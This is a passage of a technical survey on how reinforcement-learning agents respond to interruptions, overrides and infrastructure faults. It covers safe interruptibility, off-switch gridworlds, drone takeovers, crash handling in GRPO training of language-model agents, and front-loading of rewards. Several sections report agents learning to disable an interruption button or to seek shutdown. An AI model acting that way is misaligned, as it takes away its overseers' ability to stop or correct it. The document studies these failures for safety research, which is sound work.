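Q-learning passes only if it tries every action in every state infinitely often, and frequent interruptions can prevent that. Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to make the agent explore less and obey more as it gains experience. If n is the number of visits to a state, one valid choice is an exploration rate of 1/√n and θ = 1 − 1/√n. With m possible actions, the chance of trying any one of them on a given visit is then at least

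(1/m) × (1/√n) × (1/√n) = 1 / (m × n)

The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent never stops trying each action.

Since θ is the probability that the agent obeys a press of the button, an agent that has visited a state 100 times would still ignore one press in ten there. The guarantee has to hold even for an operator who interrupts at every opportunity. If interruptions are rare and don't always come in the same states, the agent could presumably obey every press and still explore enough.

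### The off-switch grid

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned the problem into a small test in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. An agent gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. The direct route crosses a tile that freezes the agent half the time, and a frozen agent keeps losing points until the attempt ends after 100 steps. A button away from the direct route disables the tile. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour to the button takes 12.

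Direct route without an interruption: 50 − 8 = 42

Direct route on average: 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29

Detour to the button: 50 − 12 = 38

An agent that maximizes its actual reward therefore disables the tile, and would do so at any interruption probability above 4/142, or about 3%. A safely interruptible agent should ignore the tile, compare 42 with 38 and take the direct route. An agent can also seek interruptions, because being switched off is its best option when the goal is out of reach and switching off ends the losses. The false endings described earlier had the same effect on a machine with negative future rewards.

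Langlois and Everitt ran their four learners on a slightly modified version of this grid. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies pressed the button, while Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not. In a second grid, the direct route passed a bottle of whisky that gave a small reward but made most later moves random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided it. Ignoring overrides is therefore a fault when the override is a form of damage.

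Q-learning's behavior can depend on which action is logged. It ignores the freezing tile only if the log contains the action the agent actually took. If the log contains "move left" whenever the policy proposed it, even when the tile held the agent in place, Q-learning will learn that moving left often fails there and will take the detour. Langlois and Everitt point out that logging the proposed action would be right for the whisky, because Q-learning would then treat drunkenness as part of the world and avoid it. An operator can therefore log executed actions for interruptions that the learner should ignore and proposed actions for damage that it should avoid.

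An agent can also pass the test for the wrong reason. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a text version of the grid without explaining the rules. One model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, averaged 41.27 on a safety score that counts only attempts without an interruption, close to the 42 points for the direct route. But its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect. When the tile froze it, the model concluded that the item "must have been picked up." The model wasn't learning during the test, so the score reflects how it read the map rather than indifference to interruption.

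### Several learners on one road

When several learners share an environment, each can also learn from the others' overrides, so ignoring its own is not enough. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes brakes by hand, but he is afraid to when Bob's car is close behind. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, and Adam can no longer brake safely. Ignoring its own overrides would not stop Bob's car from learning this, because nobody ever overrides it.

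El Mhamdi and colleagues drop the idea of a best policy, because what is best for one agent depends on the others. Their standard, dynamic safe interruptibility, requires that the agents keep trying every action in every state and that interruptions not change what an agent learns from a given state and action. Q-learners meet this standard if they observe every agent's action, but not if they observe only their own.

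Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn a point if they match. The second agent prefers 1 and chooses 0 only when exploring, in 10% of rounds. When the first agent chooses 0, it therefore earns a point 10% of the time. If, in nine rounds out of ten, an operator then forces the second agent to choose 1, that rate falls to 1%. The first agent sees only its own action, so it attributes the drop to choosing 0.

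Deleting every round in which the operator interrupted either agent brings the rate back to 10%. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that deletion works for Q-learners that see only their own actions, provided that every agent receives a signal whenever any of them is interrupted and the remaining records still cover all states and actions. The interruptions must also not depend on the outcome, though they may depend on the current state and actions.

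The last condition is easy to break. Suppose an action damages a robot one time in ten, and the operator presses the button as soon as the damage begins. If the system deletes those records, the action looks perfectly safe in the ones that remain. Orseau and Armstrong also warn that removing interrupted histories can introduce a bias. Even when the conditions hold, interruptions make some situations more common than others, so they can influence which of several stable patterns the agents settle into.

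### Getting back to work

After an interruption, an agent often has to return to where it earns rewards, and the lost time can teach it to avoid interruptions. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) tested this with a Q-learner on a grid. The agent earned 10 points per step in a work cell and lost 1 point per step anywhere else. In each 1,000-step trial, a simulated person pressed a button 50 times, and each press moved the agent away from the work cell. The agent could walk to the button and disable it.

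The remedy was to connect the agent to a simulation during each interruption, so that it still seemed to be working. In the full version, the learner stayed in the simulation while a frozen copy of the policy steered the real robot back to the work cell. In the partial version, the learner left the simulation as soon as the person released the button, and had to steer the robot back itself.

| Treatment | Recorded reward per trial | Did the agent disable the button? |
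|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Full simulation | 9,967 | No |
| Partial simulation | 9,758 | No |

The theorem that Q-learning ignores interruptions assumes that the learner records each forced move as an action. The learner in the third row probably treated the forced moves as results of its own choices, so that row probably doesn't contradict the theorem.

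The learner earned 209 fewer points per trial with the partial version than with the full one. This loss wasn't enough to make it disable the button on the original grid, but the margin was small. When Riedl and Harrison moved the button by one cell and set the reward outside the work cell to 0, the learner disabled the button every time with the partial version but still left it alone with the full one.

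The full version has its own drawback, because it logs rewards that the real robot never earned. That robot spent 263 steps per trial away from the work cell, each worth 11 points less than a step at work, so its true total was about 7,100, not 9,967. Treating the interruption as a truncation, as in the battery-swap example, should be simpler and needs no simulator. The trip back would then affect only the values of the cells along the way.

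Scheduled interruptions need a different approach because the agent should prepare for them. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that someone switches off for an hour at 2 am every night. The robot should not resist, but it should first finish what it is doing or put down what it is carrying. An agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted can't prepare this way, and Orseau and Armstrong leave the problem open.

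### Overrides that disturb memory

Even an agent that resumes in a good position may perform badly if the override has disturbed its memory. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, using simulated drones that had to reach a destination among ten moving aircraft. Each drone could track at most three aircraft at once and see its destination for only 5 of every 45 steps, so it used a recurrent network, which carries a summary of past observations from step to step. In some training flights, a supervisor took over for half a second to two seconds. During that time the policy kept proposing actions and updating its memory, but the supervisor's actions steered the drone.

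Conrad and colleagues trained the drones with PPO, which here uses two networks: an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates values. They masked the actor's update as follows:

advantage for the actor = the usual advantage if the policy was in control, and 0 if the supervisor was

If the policy proposes a left turn but the supervisor turns right and avoids a crash, the left turn gets no credit. The critic still learns from the supervisor's steps, because their rewards are real and indicate how good the drone's position was. Training also runs the policy's memory through these steps, because the policy will need it when it regains control.

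The mask can still let credit reach the wrong action in one way, because Conrad and colleagues calculate the advantages before masking them. With the same trace settings as in the earlier example, a supervisor's first manoeuvre with an advantage of −20 adds −18.8 to the advantage of the policy's last action before the takeover. When takeovers come at random times, as in this training, such errors should mostly cancel out. But if a supervisor steps in whenever another aircraft comes close, the policy could learn to avoid takeovers or to provoke them, depending on how well the supervisor flies.

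To measure the harm from takeovers, Conrad and colleagues flew pairs of missions with identical starting conditions, one with a takeover and one without. They also copied the memory from an interrupted flight into the matching uninterrupted one without changing the drone's position, and this alone raised the rate of later collisions by 4.6%. Long takeovers did the most damage. The interrupted mission failed while the uninterrupted one succeeded in 48% of pairs with a single 20-step takeover, compared with about 30% of pairs with four 5-step takeovers. Clearing the memory when a takeover ended made collisions more common, because it also erased useful information.

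A better remedy was to include information about the override in the policy's inputs. Conrad and colleagues added the policy's last proposed action and a flag for whether the supervisor had replaced it, and tried three network designs that used these inputs. Collisions after handback fell from 15% of pairs with the standard network to 4–6%, and mission failures caused by the takeover fell from 23% to 7–14%. The standard network had trained with the same takeovers and mask, so the reductions come from the new inputs and designs.

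The new designs also helped when a human operator took over. In 40 flights per design, the share of missions lost to the takeover fell from about 65% to between 21% and 25%. The designs were less reliable when the supervisor stepped in every time another aircraft came too close, and one of the three barely improved on the standard network in that test.

All of these flights were in a simplified two-dimensional simulation, and the policies did not keep learning after training. The results also leave out every pair in which a drone crashed during the takeover or within 1.5 seconds of handback. Conrad and colleagues excluded these pairs to avoid blaming the policy when a supervisor handed back control just before a collision. This is reasonable, but it may also hide crashes that the policy caused just after it regained control. The operator of a drone that kept learning in service would also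 have to decide which of those crashes should count against the policy.

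## Infrastructure failures in the training of language-model agents

The same problem with crashes occurs on a much larger scale when training language-model agents. A single update can use thousands of task attempts, and some of the machines running them will fail. If the trainer gives a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 for anything else, it records the same 0 whether the agent wrote bad code or its server crashed.

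### Scoring within a group

Many of these trainers do without a value function. The agent attempts each task several times, and the trainer compares the attempts with one another. A widely used version of this group-relative training is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which computes

A(i) = [R(i) − mean(R)] / sd(R)

Here A(i) is the advantage of attempt i, R(i) is its reward, and mean(R) and sd(R) are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. The trainer applies A(i) to every token the agent wrote in that attempt, making those tokens more likely if A(i) is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all attempts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the task adds nothing to the update.

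For rewards of 0 and 1, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, simplify the formula. If k of n attempts succeed, then

advantage of a success = √[(n − k) / k]

advantage of a failure = −√[k / (n − k)]

Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times. Four attempts succeed, three fail, and a server crash cuts off the last. If the trainer scores the crashed attempt as a failure, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Successes get +1 and failures get −1, including the crashed attempt, which might have been about to succeed. If the trainer removes the crashed attempt before scoring, four of seven attempts succeed, so each success gets +0.87 and each failure gets −1.15.

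A trainer could also score all eight attempts and then mask the crashed one, so that its tokens don't enter the update. The other seven keep their scores of +1 and −1, which now add up to +1 instead of 0. Compared with removing the crashed attempt before scoring, this hardly changes the gap between successes and failures, but it raises each of the seven scores by about 0.14. Raising every score equally mostly adds noise, so this error is probably much less harmful than penalizing the crashed attempt.

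The harm from a false failure depends on how the other seven attempts went:

| Successes among the other seven | Crashed attempt, if scored as a failure | Each success, if the crash counts | Each success, if the trainer removes the crash first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −2.65 | +0.38 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | +0.87 |
| 1 | −0.38 | +2.65 | +2.45 |
| 0 | 0 | – | – |

A crash therefore does the most damage on tasks the agent has already mastered. If one attempt in a group of 32 crashes and the other 31 succeed, the crashed attempt would get an advantage of −5.57. If server faults hit 0.5% of attempts at random, about 15% of groups of that size would contain at least one faulted attempt.

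An environment that breaks every attempt does less harm than one that breaks only some. All the rewards are 0, so the advantages are 0 too, and the agent learns nothing false from the attempts, although they waste computing time.

### Faults of the agent and faults of the server

Pu and colleagues' method, CANOPY, uses this kind of training. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open language model, on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes and runs Python code to operate simulated everyday apps. The reward is 1 if an attempt passes all the task's tests and 0 otherwise. Each of the 90 updates used 2,880 attempts, 32 at each of 90 tasks.

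An agent that runs arbitrary code can cause every kind of failure that a server can. CANOPY's fault rule therefore depends on the cause of a failure and not on its type:

| What went wrong | Agent-caused: score 0 | Server-caused: remove |
|---|---|---|
| Memory ran out | The attempt's own code used too much | Another attempt on the same worker used too much |
| The attempt stopped responding | The agent wrote an infinite loop or made a harmful pattern of calls | The worker process crashed or hung |
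| The environment's state became corrupt | The agent's requests damaged only its own attempt | The damage crossed from one attempt to another |

Before computing the group's mean and standard deviation, the trainer also removes attempts that end in a failed infrastructure request. It leaves their tokens out of the loss. If the remaining attempts all succeeded or all failed, the group produces no update from the task reward.

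Removal costs some data, especially on hard tasks. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group of n contains both successes and failures is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is 5%, a group of eight attempts has a 34% chance of containing both a success and a failure. Removing one attempt cuts this to 30%. In a group of 32, removing one lowers the chance only from 81% to 80%, so CANOPY's fault rule has little effect on it because CANOPY uses large groups.

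By the last update, the average training reward was 0.997, so about 3 attempts in 1,000 failed. If server faults had turned another 5 in 1,000 into failures, most of the recorded failures would have been false.

Before Pu and colleagues stabilised their server, training stalled at about 47% of test tasks completed. Afterwards, comparable training methods reached 73 to 74% under the same evaluation. This gain of 26 to 27 percentage points is larger than the effect of any training choice they tested. For example, cutting the group size from 32 to 8 lowered the completion rate by 16.4 percentage points, and splitting each batch into two updates lowered it by 17.4.

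The gain should not be credited entirely to removing faulty attempts, because the new server also capped each worker's memory, replaced unhealthy workers and isolated attempts from one another. Pu and colleagues attribute the earlier plateau to silent corruption of the environment. A fault rule can remove only faults that some program detects, so preventing the corruption may well have mattered more. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the benefit of fewer false failures from that of fewer lost attempts.

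They also did not count how many attempts the rule removed, so they cannot report an exclusion rate. They did not run the obvious check of training again with every excluded attempt scored as a failure. In their logs, no attempt ended because text generation aborted, but we cannot tell from this how often the environment failed.

The rule can err in either direction. If the agent exhausts the memory but the software attributes the failure to the server, the software discards the attempt and the agent avoids a penalty it should have received. If the software attributes a server fault to the agent, the attempt still counts as the agent's failure. Pu and colleagues know of no exact test for telling the two causes apart, because the agent's code runs among the environment's processes.

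### Timeouts and exhausted memory

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) use simpler rules in their OpenThoughts-Agent project, described in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming tasks, with eight attempts per task. Their trainer masks temporary sandbox and network errors, but gives a score of 0 to attempts that time out, run out of memory or produce output that the software cannot parse. They do not specify whether the mask applies before or after scoring. The system retries a failed attempt up to three times, waiting one to ten minutes before each retry.

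*ClawGym II* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trains models through harnesses such as Claude Code. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context. Like CANOPY, *ClawGym II* drops an attempt before scoring if the sandbox fails to start or returns a network error.

| Event | Pu and colleagues, AppWorld | Raoof and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected sandbox or network fault | Remove before scoring | Mask | Remove before scoring |
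| Timeout | Score 0 if the agent caused it, otherwise remove | Score 0 | Stop the attempt, with no stated reward |
| Exhausted memory | Score 0 if the agent caused it, otherwise remove | Score 0 | No stated rule |

OpenThoughts-Agent and CANOPY treat exhausted memory differently, partly because their systems differ. OpenThoughts-Agent gives each attempt its own sandbox with 2 gigabytes of memory, so one attempt should not be able to use up another's share, and scoring exhausted memory as a failure is reasonable. In CANOPY, attempts can share a worker, so the same rule would sometimes penalise an agent for memory that another attempt used.

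Timeouts are harder to attribute to either the agent or the infrastructure, because how much an agent can do within a time limit depends on the speed of the server. OpenThoughts-Agent stops each attempt after 30 minutes and has no limit on the number of turns. Raoof and colleagues note that an attempt taking ten minutes with an 8-billion-parameter model might take an hour with a 32-billion-parameter model, even with the same number of turns. When they evaluated finished models, they therefore multiplied the time limits by 2 for the smaller model and 16 for the larger, up to a maximum of two hours.

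The same problem can arise when a server slows down during training. Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times, with four attempts taking 10 minutes and four taking 20. All eight succeed, so every advantage is zero. If the server runs at half speed, the longer attempts need 40 minutes and time out. The short attempts then get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, so the agent learns to prefer short solutions only because the server was slow. Limiting turns or tokens instead of time avoids this. CANOPY's main limits on AppWorld were 50 turns and about 32,000 tokens, although its server also had timeouts for individual requests.

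Removing every timed-out attempt would create a different problem, because agents can also cause timeouts by wasting time. In one of Raoof and colleagues' training runs, the average reward peaked near 0.51 and then fell to about 0.13, while timeouts rose to about 80% of attempts. The agent was writing more reasoning and making fewer useful tool calls. Raoof and colleagues attribute the collapse to the agent exploring too much, which fits its longer reasoning. In another run with the same set-up on different tasks, timeouts stayed between 18% and 36% of attempts and the reward rose from 0.54 to 0.73. Scoring timeouts as 0 did not prevent the collapse in the first run, but removing them would have taken away the penalty for running out of time.

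How timeouts are counted can also change whether training appears to have worked. Raoof and colleagues tested a checkpoint from before the collapse on a set of software repairs. With timeouts and errors counted as 0, the average reward had risen from 0.19 to 0.33 during training. Among attempts that finished, it had fallen from 0.652 to 0.541. These figures imply that the share of attempts that finished rose from about 29% to 61%. The agent now finished many harder attempts that would previously have timed out, which lowered the average among finished attempts.

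Song and colleagues are less clear about timeouts. They list timeouts among infrastructure failures unrelated to the model, but the exclusion rule they state covers only explicit sandbox failures. Their rewards normally depend on the files an agent leaves behind, so an attempt that times out might still earn some reward for partial work.

They also discard an attempt if its record splits into too many branches, which usually means that the model has been repeatedly generating the same step or failing at it. This excludes confusing records from training. But the agent may well have caused the repetition, and it is not penalized when the attempt is discarded.

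Song and colleagues also guard against a parser fault that could easily be mistaken for the agent's. Some harnesses parse a tool call while the model is still writing it, and the parser occasionally cuts off a correct call. To prevent this, they wait until the model has finished and then parse the text once. Without this step, a rule that scores all parsing errors as 0 would penalize the agent for the parser's mistake.

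They also compare attempts only with others that used the same harness, because an attempt could otherwise score badly just because its harness was harder to use. If half of a group ran on a slow machine, the same reasoning would support grouping attempts by server speed.

Pu and colleagues used harsher rewards when they trained a second model to repair software. A patch that failed its tests earned 0, but a crash, a timeout, a missing patch or one that could not be applied earned −0.2. Even this small penalty can have a large effect, because rewards are divided by their standard deviation. In a group of 16 with fifteen wrong patches and one crash, the crash gets −3.87 and each wrong patch gets +0.26. If the server caused the crash and this went undetected, the update would reinforce fifteen wrong patches.

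### Telling a slow agent from a broken environment

In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) offer a rubric for classifying failures after an attempt ends. They work with Harbor, the software that OpenThoughts-Agent uses to run its sandboxes. Their category "Agent Timeout" excludes cases in which the verifier, the program that checks the result, ran out of time. It also excludes crashes caused by a broken environment, which belong under "Environment Block".

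This distinction is useful, but a trainer should not treat every verifier timeout as a server fault. An infinite loop in the agent's program may also make the verifier hang, and removing the attempt would then hide the agent's failure. CANOPY's test of who caused the fault handles this case better if the software can find the cause.

Finding the cause of a failure is difficult even for people reading the full record. Two experienced annotators labelled 200 attempts for 12 kinds of failure, including several unrelated to infrastructure. Their agreement was 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model that Shi and colleagues used to label 6,028 attempts scored 0.51 against the reference labels. Human labelling would also be impractical for CANOPY's main run, which produced 259,200 attempts.

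Some environment faults are easier to see across many attempts than in one. Shi and colleagues found four tasks in the GAIA2 benchmark in which the verifier waited for simulated events that the software never triggered, so every attempt timed out whatever the agent did. A task on which even strong agents always time out is worth inspecting, because someone reading a single log might conclude that the agent was slow. Under the formula, such a task would produce no update in training if every timeout scored 0.

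### Successful retries in failed attempts

Removing crashed attempts leaves open how to assign credit within the remaining ones. An agent may call a tool, get an error, correct the call and receive a useful result, then make an arithmetic mistake in its answer. GRPO gives every token in that attempt the same negative advantage, including the tokens in the successful retry.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines how this affects training. In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to solve maths problems by running code. Its accuracy first improved, then fell below that of a model trained without tools. It kept using tools about as often, but a smaller share of its calls ran successfully.

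The experiment used multi-turn GRPO, which counts an attempt's reward once for each of its turns when it computes the group's mean and standard deviation. Suppose four correct attempts each have two turns, a tool call of 100 tokens and an answer. Four incorrect attempts each have four turns: a call that fails, a retry that works, another call and a wrong answer. If these calls also take 100 tokens each, the calculation is:

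| Attempts | Turns | Tool-call tokens | Advantage per token | Total tool credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8 | 400 | +1.41 | +566 |
| Incorrect | 16 | 1,200 | −0.71 | −849 |

The total is −283, even though half the attempts succeeded and all of them used tools. The general formula, with rewards of 0 and 1, is

tool credit = (M × σ / N) × (c − w)

where M is the number of turns, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards across turns, and N is the number of tokens the agent wrote. The letters c and w stand for the average number of tool-call tokens per turn in correct and wrong attempts. In the example, c is 50 and w is 75. Tool credit is therefore negative whenever wrong attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn, even if most attempts are correct.

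Retries help create this imbalance. The models were more likely to call a tool after a failed call than after a successful one, and retries were more common in attempts that ended incorrectly. Some of the penalty may be deserved, since an agent that keeps writing broken code should learn to write better code. But the trainer also penalises the corrections, which the agent should learn to make after an error.

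When the trainer gives every token equal weight, a long failed attempt counts for more than a short success, which makes the imbalance worse. In 73.6% of training batches, tool credit was negative under this weighting but would have been positive if each attempt had equal weight.

CANOPY's results seem to show the opposite, but the two findings are probably compatible. Pu and colleagues also weight tokens equally, because they want long attempts in which the agent recovers from errors to count fully. Averaging within each attempt first lowered performance by 5.4 points. Late in training, nearly all of CANOPY's attempts succeeded, so its long attempts were mostly worth imitating. If long attempts mostly fail, the same weighting amplifies their penalties. Each of CANOPY's comparisons rests on a single training run.

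*When Credit Turns Against Tools* proposes a correction called TACA (transition-aware credit assignment), which has three parts:

- Advantage Projection finds the average advantage of all tool-call tokens in a group. If it is negative, the trainer adds just enough to each of those tokens to bring the average to zero.
- Decision Contrast compares the average reward of attempts that used tools with that of attempts that answered directly. It then adjusts the tokens that open a tool call or an answer, with a smaller adjustment when either kind of attempt is rare.
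- Supervised Replay stores tool calls from correct attempts and trains the model to reproduce them in their original contexts.

In the example, the average advantage of a tool-call token is −283/1,600, or −0.18. Advantage Projection removes this overall pressure against tool calls by adding 0.18 to each token's advantage, which raises it from 1.41 to 1.59 in correct attempts and from −0.71 to −0.53 in incorrect ones. The correction doesn't identify which calls were good, so the successful retry is still penalized, and its penalty shrinks by the same amount as that of the failed call before it.

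Accuracy improved for all four models tested, averaged over six maths benchmarks:

| Model | Multi-turn GRPO | TACA | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.63% | 33.24% | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.90% | 43.51% | 3.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.59% | 45.97% | 3.38 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.61% | 15.17% | 1.56 |

The smallest Qwen model's rate of successful purchases in a simulated shopping task also rose from 56.8% to 67.2%. Removing any one part of TACA lowered that model's score on the maths benchmarks by between 2.66 and 3.03 points. Correcting the negative credit therefore seems to help, but replaying good calls helps about as much. The paper leaves differences between training seeds to later work, so the smaller gains are less certain.

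When a harness prompts the model to rewrite a malformed call, Song and colleagues drop the abandoned version from training and keep the one that the harness continued from. The malformed call then gets neither credit nor blame. The rewritten call still gets credit or blame based on the outcome of the whole attempt, so a later mistake can count against a good retry.

Infrastructure can add to the problem without ending an attempt. In the maths experiments, each call had three seconds to run. A slow sandbox could make correct code time out, and the agent would see an error and retry, much as the model in Belayer's test reacted to an injected memory error. This would lengthen the attempt, and if the final answer was wrong, every retry would count against tool use. A rule that discards attempts only when a server dies would keep such an attempt. Advantage Projection might soften the penalty,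 but the experiments did not test it on sandbox faults.

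## Front-loading before interruptions

Server faults can push an agent away from tool calls it should keep making. Interruptions can also push a learner towards early rewards, even when later ones are larger. Two separate errors can cause this front-loading. Software may record an interruption as the end of an episode, which affects learners that plan ahead. A failure may also cut off slow rewards so that the log keeps only the fast ones, which affects even a simple bandit.

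### Interruptions recorded as endings

Suppose an interruption comes with probability p at every step, and the software records each one as a termination. The target is then r if an interruption comes and r + γ × V(s′) if it doesn't, which averages to

r + γ × (1 − p) × V(s′)

The learner therefore behaves as if its discount factor were γ × (1 − p). With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, that is 0.9801.

Suppose the learner can choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 1.5 in 30 steps. With the correct discount factor, the later reward has a present value of 1.5 × 0.99³⁰ = 1.11, so the learner should wait. False endings lower that present value to 1.5 × 0.9801³⁰ = 0.82, so the learner takes the 1. The longest it will wait for the 1.5 falls from 40 steps to 20.

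This learner is always impatient because it cannot predict the next interruption. A clock lets it predict interruptions that happen on a schedule. Suppose that a step lasts a minute and the system restarts at 2 am every night. Without a clock, the learner is interrupted in one step out of 1,440, so the later reward is still worth 1.09 and the learner correctly waits for it. With a clock, it learns that actions it starts before 2 am bring no reward after 2 am. At noon it still waits for the 1.5, but at 1:45 am it takes the 1, because the larger reward would arrive at 2:15.

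Both patterns appear in Pardo and colleagues' simulations. The grid learner without a clock always headed for the nearer goal, while the hopper with a clock threw itself forward just before the time limit.

Recording the restart as a truncation normally restores the correct discount factor, because the learner bootstraps from the last state. But if the clock is an input to the value function, the 2 am state is always the last one in the record, so the learner has no data on what follows it and never updates its value. If values are stored in a table that starts at zero, that value stays at zero, and the truncation has the same effect as an ending. Hiding the clock from the value function avoids this, at least when the time of day doesn't otherwise affect the rewards.

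### Feedback that stops early

A bandit has no discount factor to distort, but it can still front-load if a failure removes the later part of a reward.

Suppose item X earns an average of 0.10 per showing, all of it within two hours. Item Y earns only 0.04 in that time but reaches 0.14 after a day. If a failure cuts off feedback after two hours for half of all decisions, Y's measured average is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.09. X stays at 0.10 and wins, although Y really earns 40% more. In general,

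measured average = full average − c × (reward that comes after the cut)

where c is the share of decisions that the failure cuts off. Y loses to X whenever c is above 40%.

That is a large share, but a short test can easily reach it. Suppose an operator shows both items for two days, Y's readers tend to come back about a day later, and the click log fails at the end of the second day. The log then contains the full reward for nearly all of the first day's showings, but only the early part for the second day's. In a system that runs for months with occasional failures, c is much smaller. If failures cut off 2% of decisions, they reverse the ranking only when Y's true advantage is below 0.002.

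Losing whole records would do less harm. If the failure erased half of all decisions at random, along with their early rewards, X and Y would still average 0.10 and 0.14, and the learner would just need more data. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result about regret, the reward a learner loses compared with always choosing the best option. The paper's bound on regret roughly doubles if feedback goes missing half the time for reasons unrelated to the reward.

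Their results are much less reassuring when the delay depends on the reward. For example, if failures to click show up sooner than clicks, the rewards seen so far are too low on average. The bias can be upward for one option and downward for another, so the best option can look worse than an inferior one. Lancewicki and colleagues handle this by widening the margin of error around each option's average to allow for the missing feedback, but this means a longer wait. If the two best options differ by 0.04 in average reward, the extra regret grows with the time it takes for 99% of all feedback to arrive. If an outage permanently destroys half of the feedback, 99% never arrives and the guarantee no longer limits the regret.

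*Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (2020) points to a related problem when some options take longer than others to return rewards. A learner that has seen few rewards from an option may not be able to tell whether the option is poor or just slow. *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (2026) discusses one cautious answer, which is to fill in each missing reward with the highest value it could have had. This prevents a slow option from being ruled out merely because its feedback is missing, but the learner will probably send more traffic to poor options whose feedback is also missing.

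For podcasts, the reward Spotify cares about is listening over 60 days. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) describe a system that predicts the full reward from the listening recorded so far. It uses complete records of older shows to learn how early listening relates to later listening, and it tracks how uncertain each prediction is. They report that it clearly outperformed methods that used only short-term rewards or waited for the full 60 days. Spotify now uses the idea in production.

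A predictor like this could also correct the comparison of X and Y. If items like Y usually go from 0.04 to 0.14, it would assign a value of about 0.14 to a record that stops at two hours. But the log has to mark the later hours as missing, because if it fills them with zeros, the predictor will treat them as a loss of reader interest.

### When acting early is right

Front-loading occurs only if some actions yield reward sooner than others and the software records the interruption incorrectly. To time its behaviour to a particular interruption, the system must also have a way to predict it, such as a clock, a maintenance schedule or a rise in server load.

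Real recommenders often meet the timing condition. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes a one-week test in twelve markets, in which one policy chose items for the listening they would produce over 60 days. That policy mostly picked different items from the control policy, and the median user in its group listened for over 80% more minutes in those 60 days. A learner that did not account for later listening could therefore recommend quite different shows.

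Whether the cut is misrecorded is harder to judge, because sometimes the later reward really is gone. If an interruption ends all future reward, then γ × (1 − p) is the correct discount factor and the learner is right to take the 1. Many systems will be somewhere in between. Let k be the share of interruptions that really destroy the later reward. The correct discount factor is then

γ × (1 − k × p)

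In the example, the learner should wait for the 1.5 if k is below about 35% and otherwise take the 1. So a learner that front-loads may be right to do so even if the software is wrong about most of the interruptions.

The same applies to the two items. If an outage stops readers from ever coming back to Y, the missing 0.10 is a real loss, and Y earned 0.09. But whether to prefer X next week depends on whether outages will be as common then. After a single accident, Y is probably still the better choice.

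*Late but Valuable* (2026) gives a clear case in which delay causes real loss. A chemical reaction or a cell culture keeps changing while a language model thinks, and a late answer can waste the sample and the instrument time, so an agent is right to settle for a quick answer there. Similarly, Orseau and Armstrong's robot should put down what it is carrying before someone switches it off at 2 am.

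An operator can't use the learner's behaviour to tell these cases apart, because the learner acts early whether it is well informed or misled. Evidence of what happened to the later rewards is more useful. If a shop's payment records show that customers bought as usual while the click log was down, the learner has no good reason to hurry before the next log failure.

### Choosing between policy versions

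Front-loading can also arise when no single learner is impatient, because people choose which policy versions to keep. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how such selection can bring out an incentive that the learner itself ignores. In one of their tests, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past choices. At each step it earns:

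| Previous choice | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the agent was supposed to defect to maximize only the current step's reward. An agent that cooperated most of the time failed the test.

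Ordinary policy-gradient learners almost always passed. But when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, many learners came to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent copying. The learning rule still ignored the future, but selection was based on the final step, and agents that happened to cooperate were more likely to enter that step with a point from their own past cooperation.

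Even without selection, a form of Q-learning with a discount factor of zero ended up cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. It usually repeated its previous choice, so it mostly saw the results of each choice after having just made the same choice. This made cooperation look better than it was. Without a favourable start, the learner always defected.

Cooperating here means giving up reward now for more later, the opposite of front-loading. The case is still relevant to front-loading because selection can favour a particular timing of rewards even if the learner doesn't. Which timing it favours depends on when the operator measures the score.

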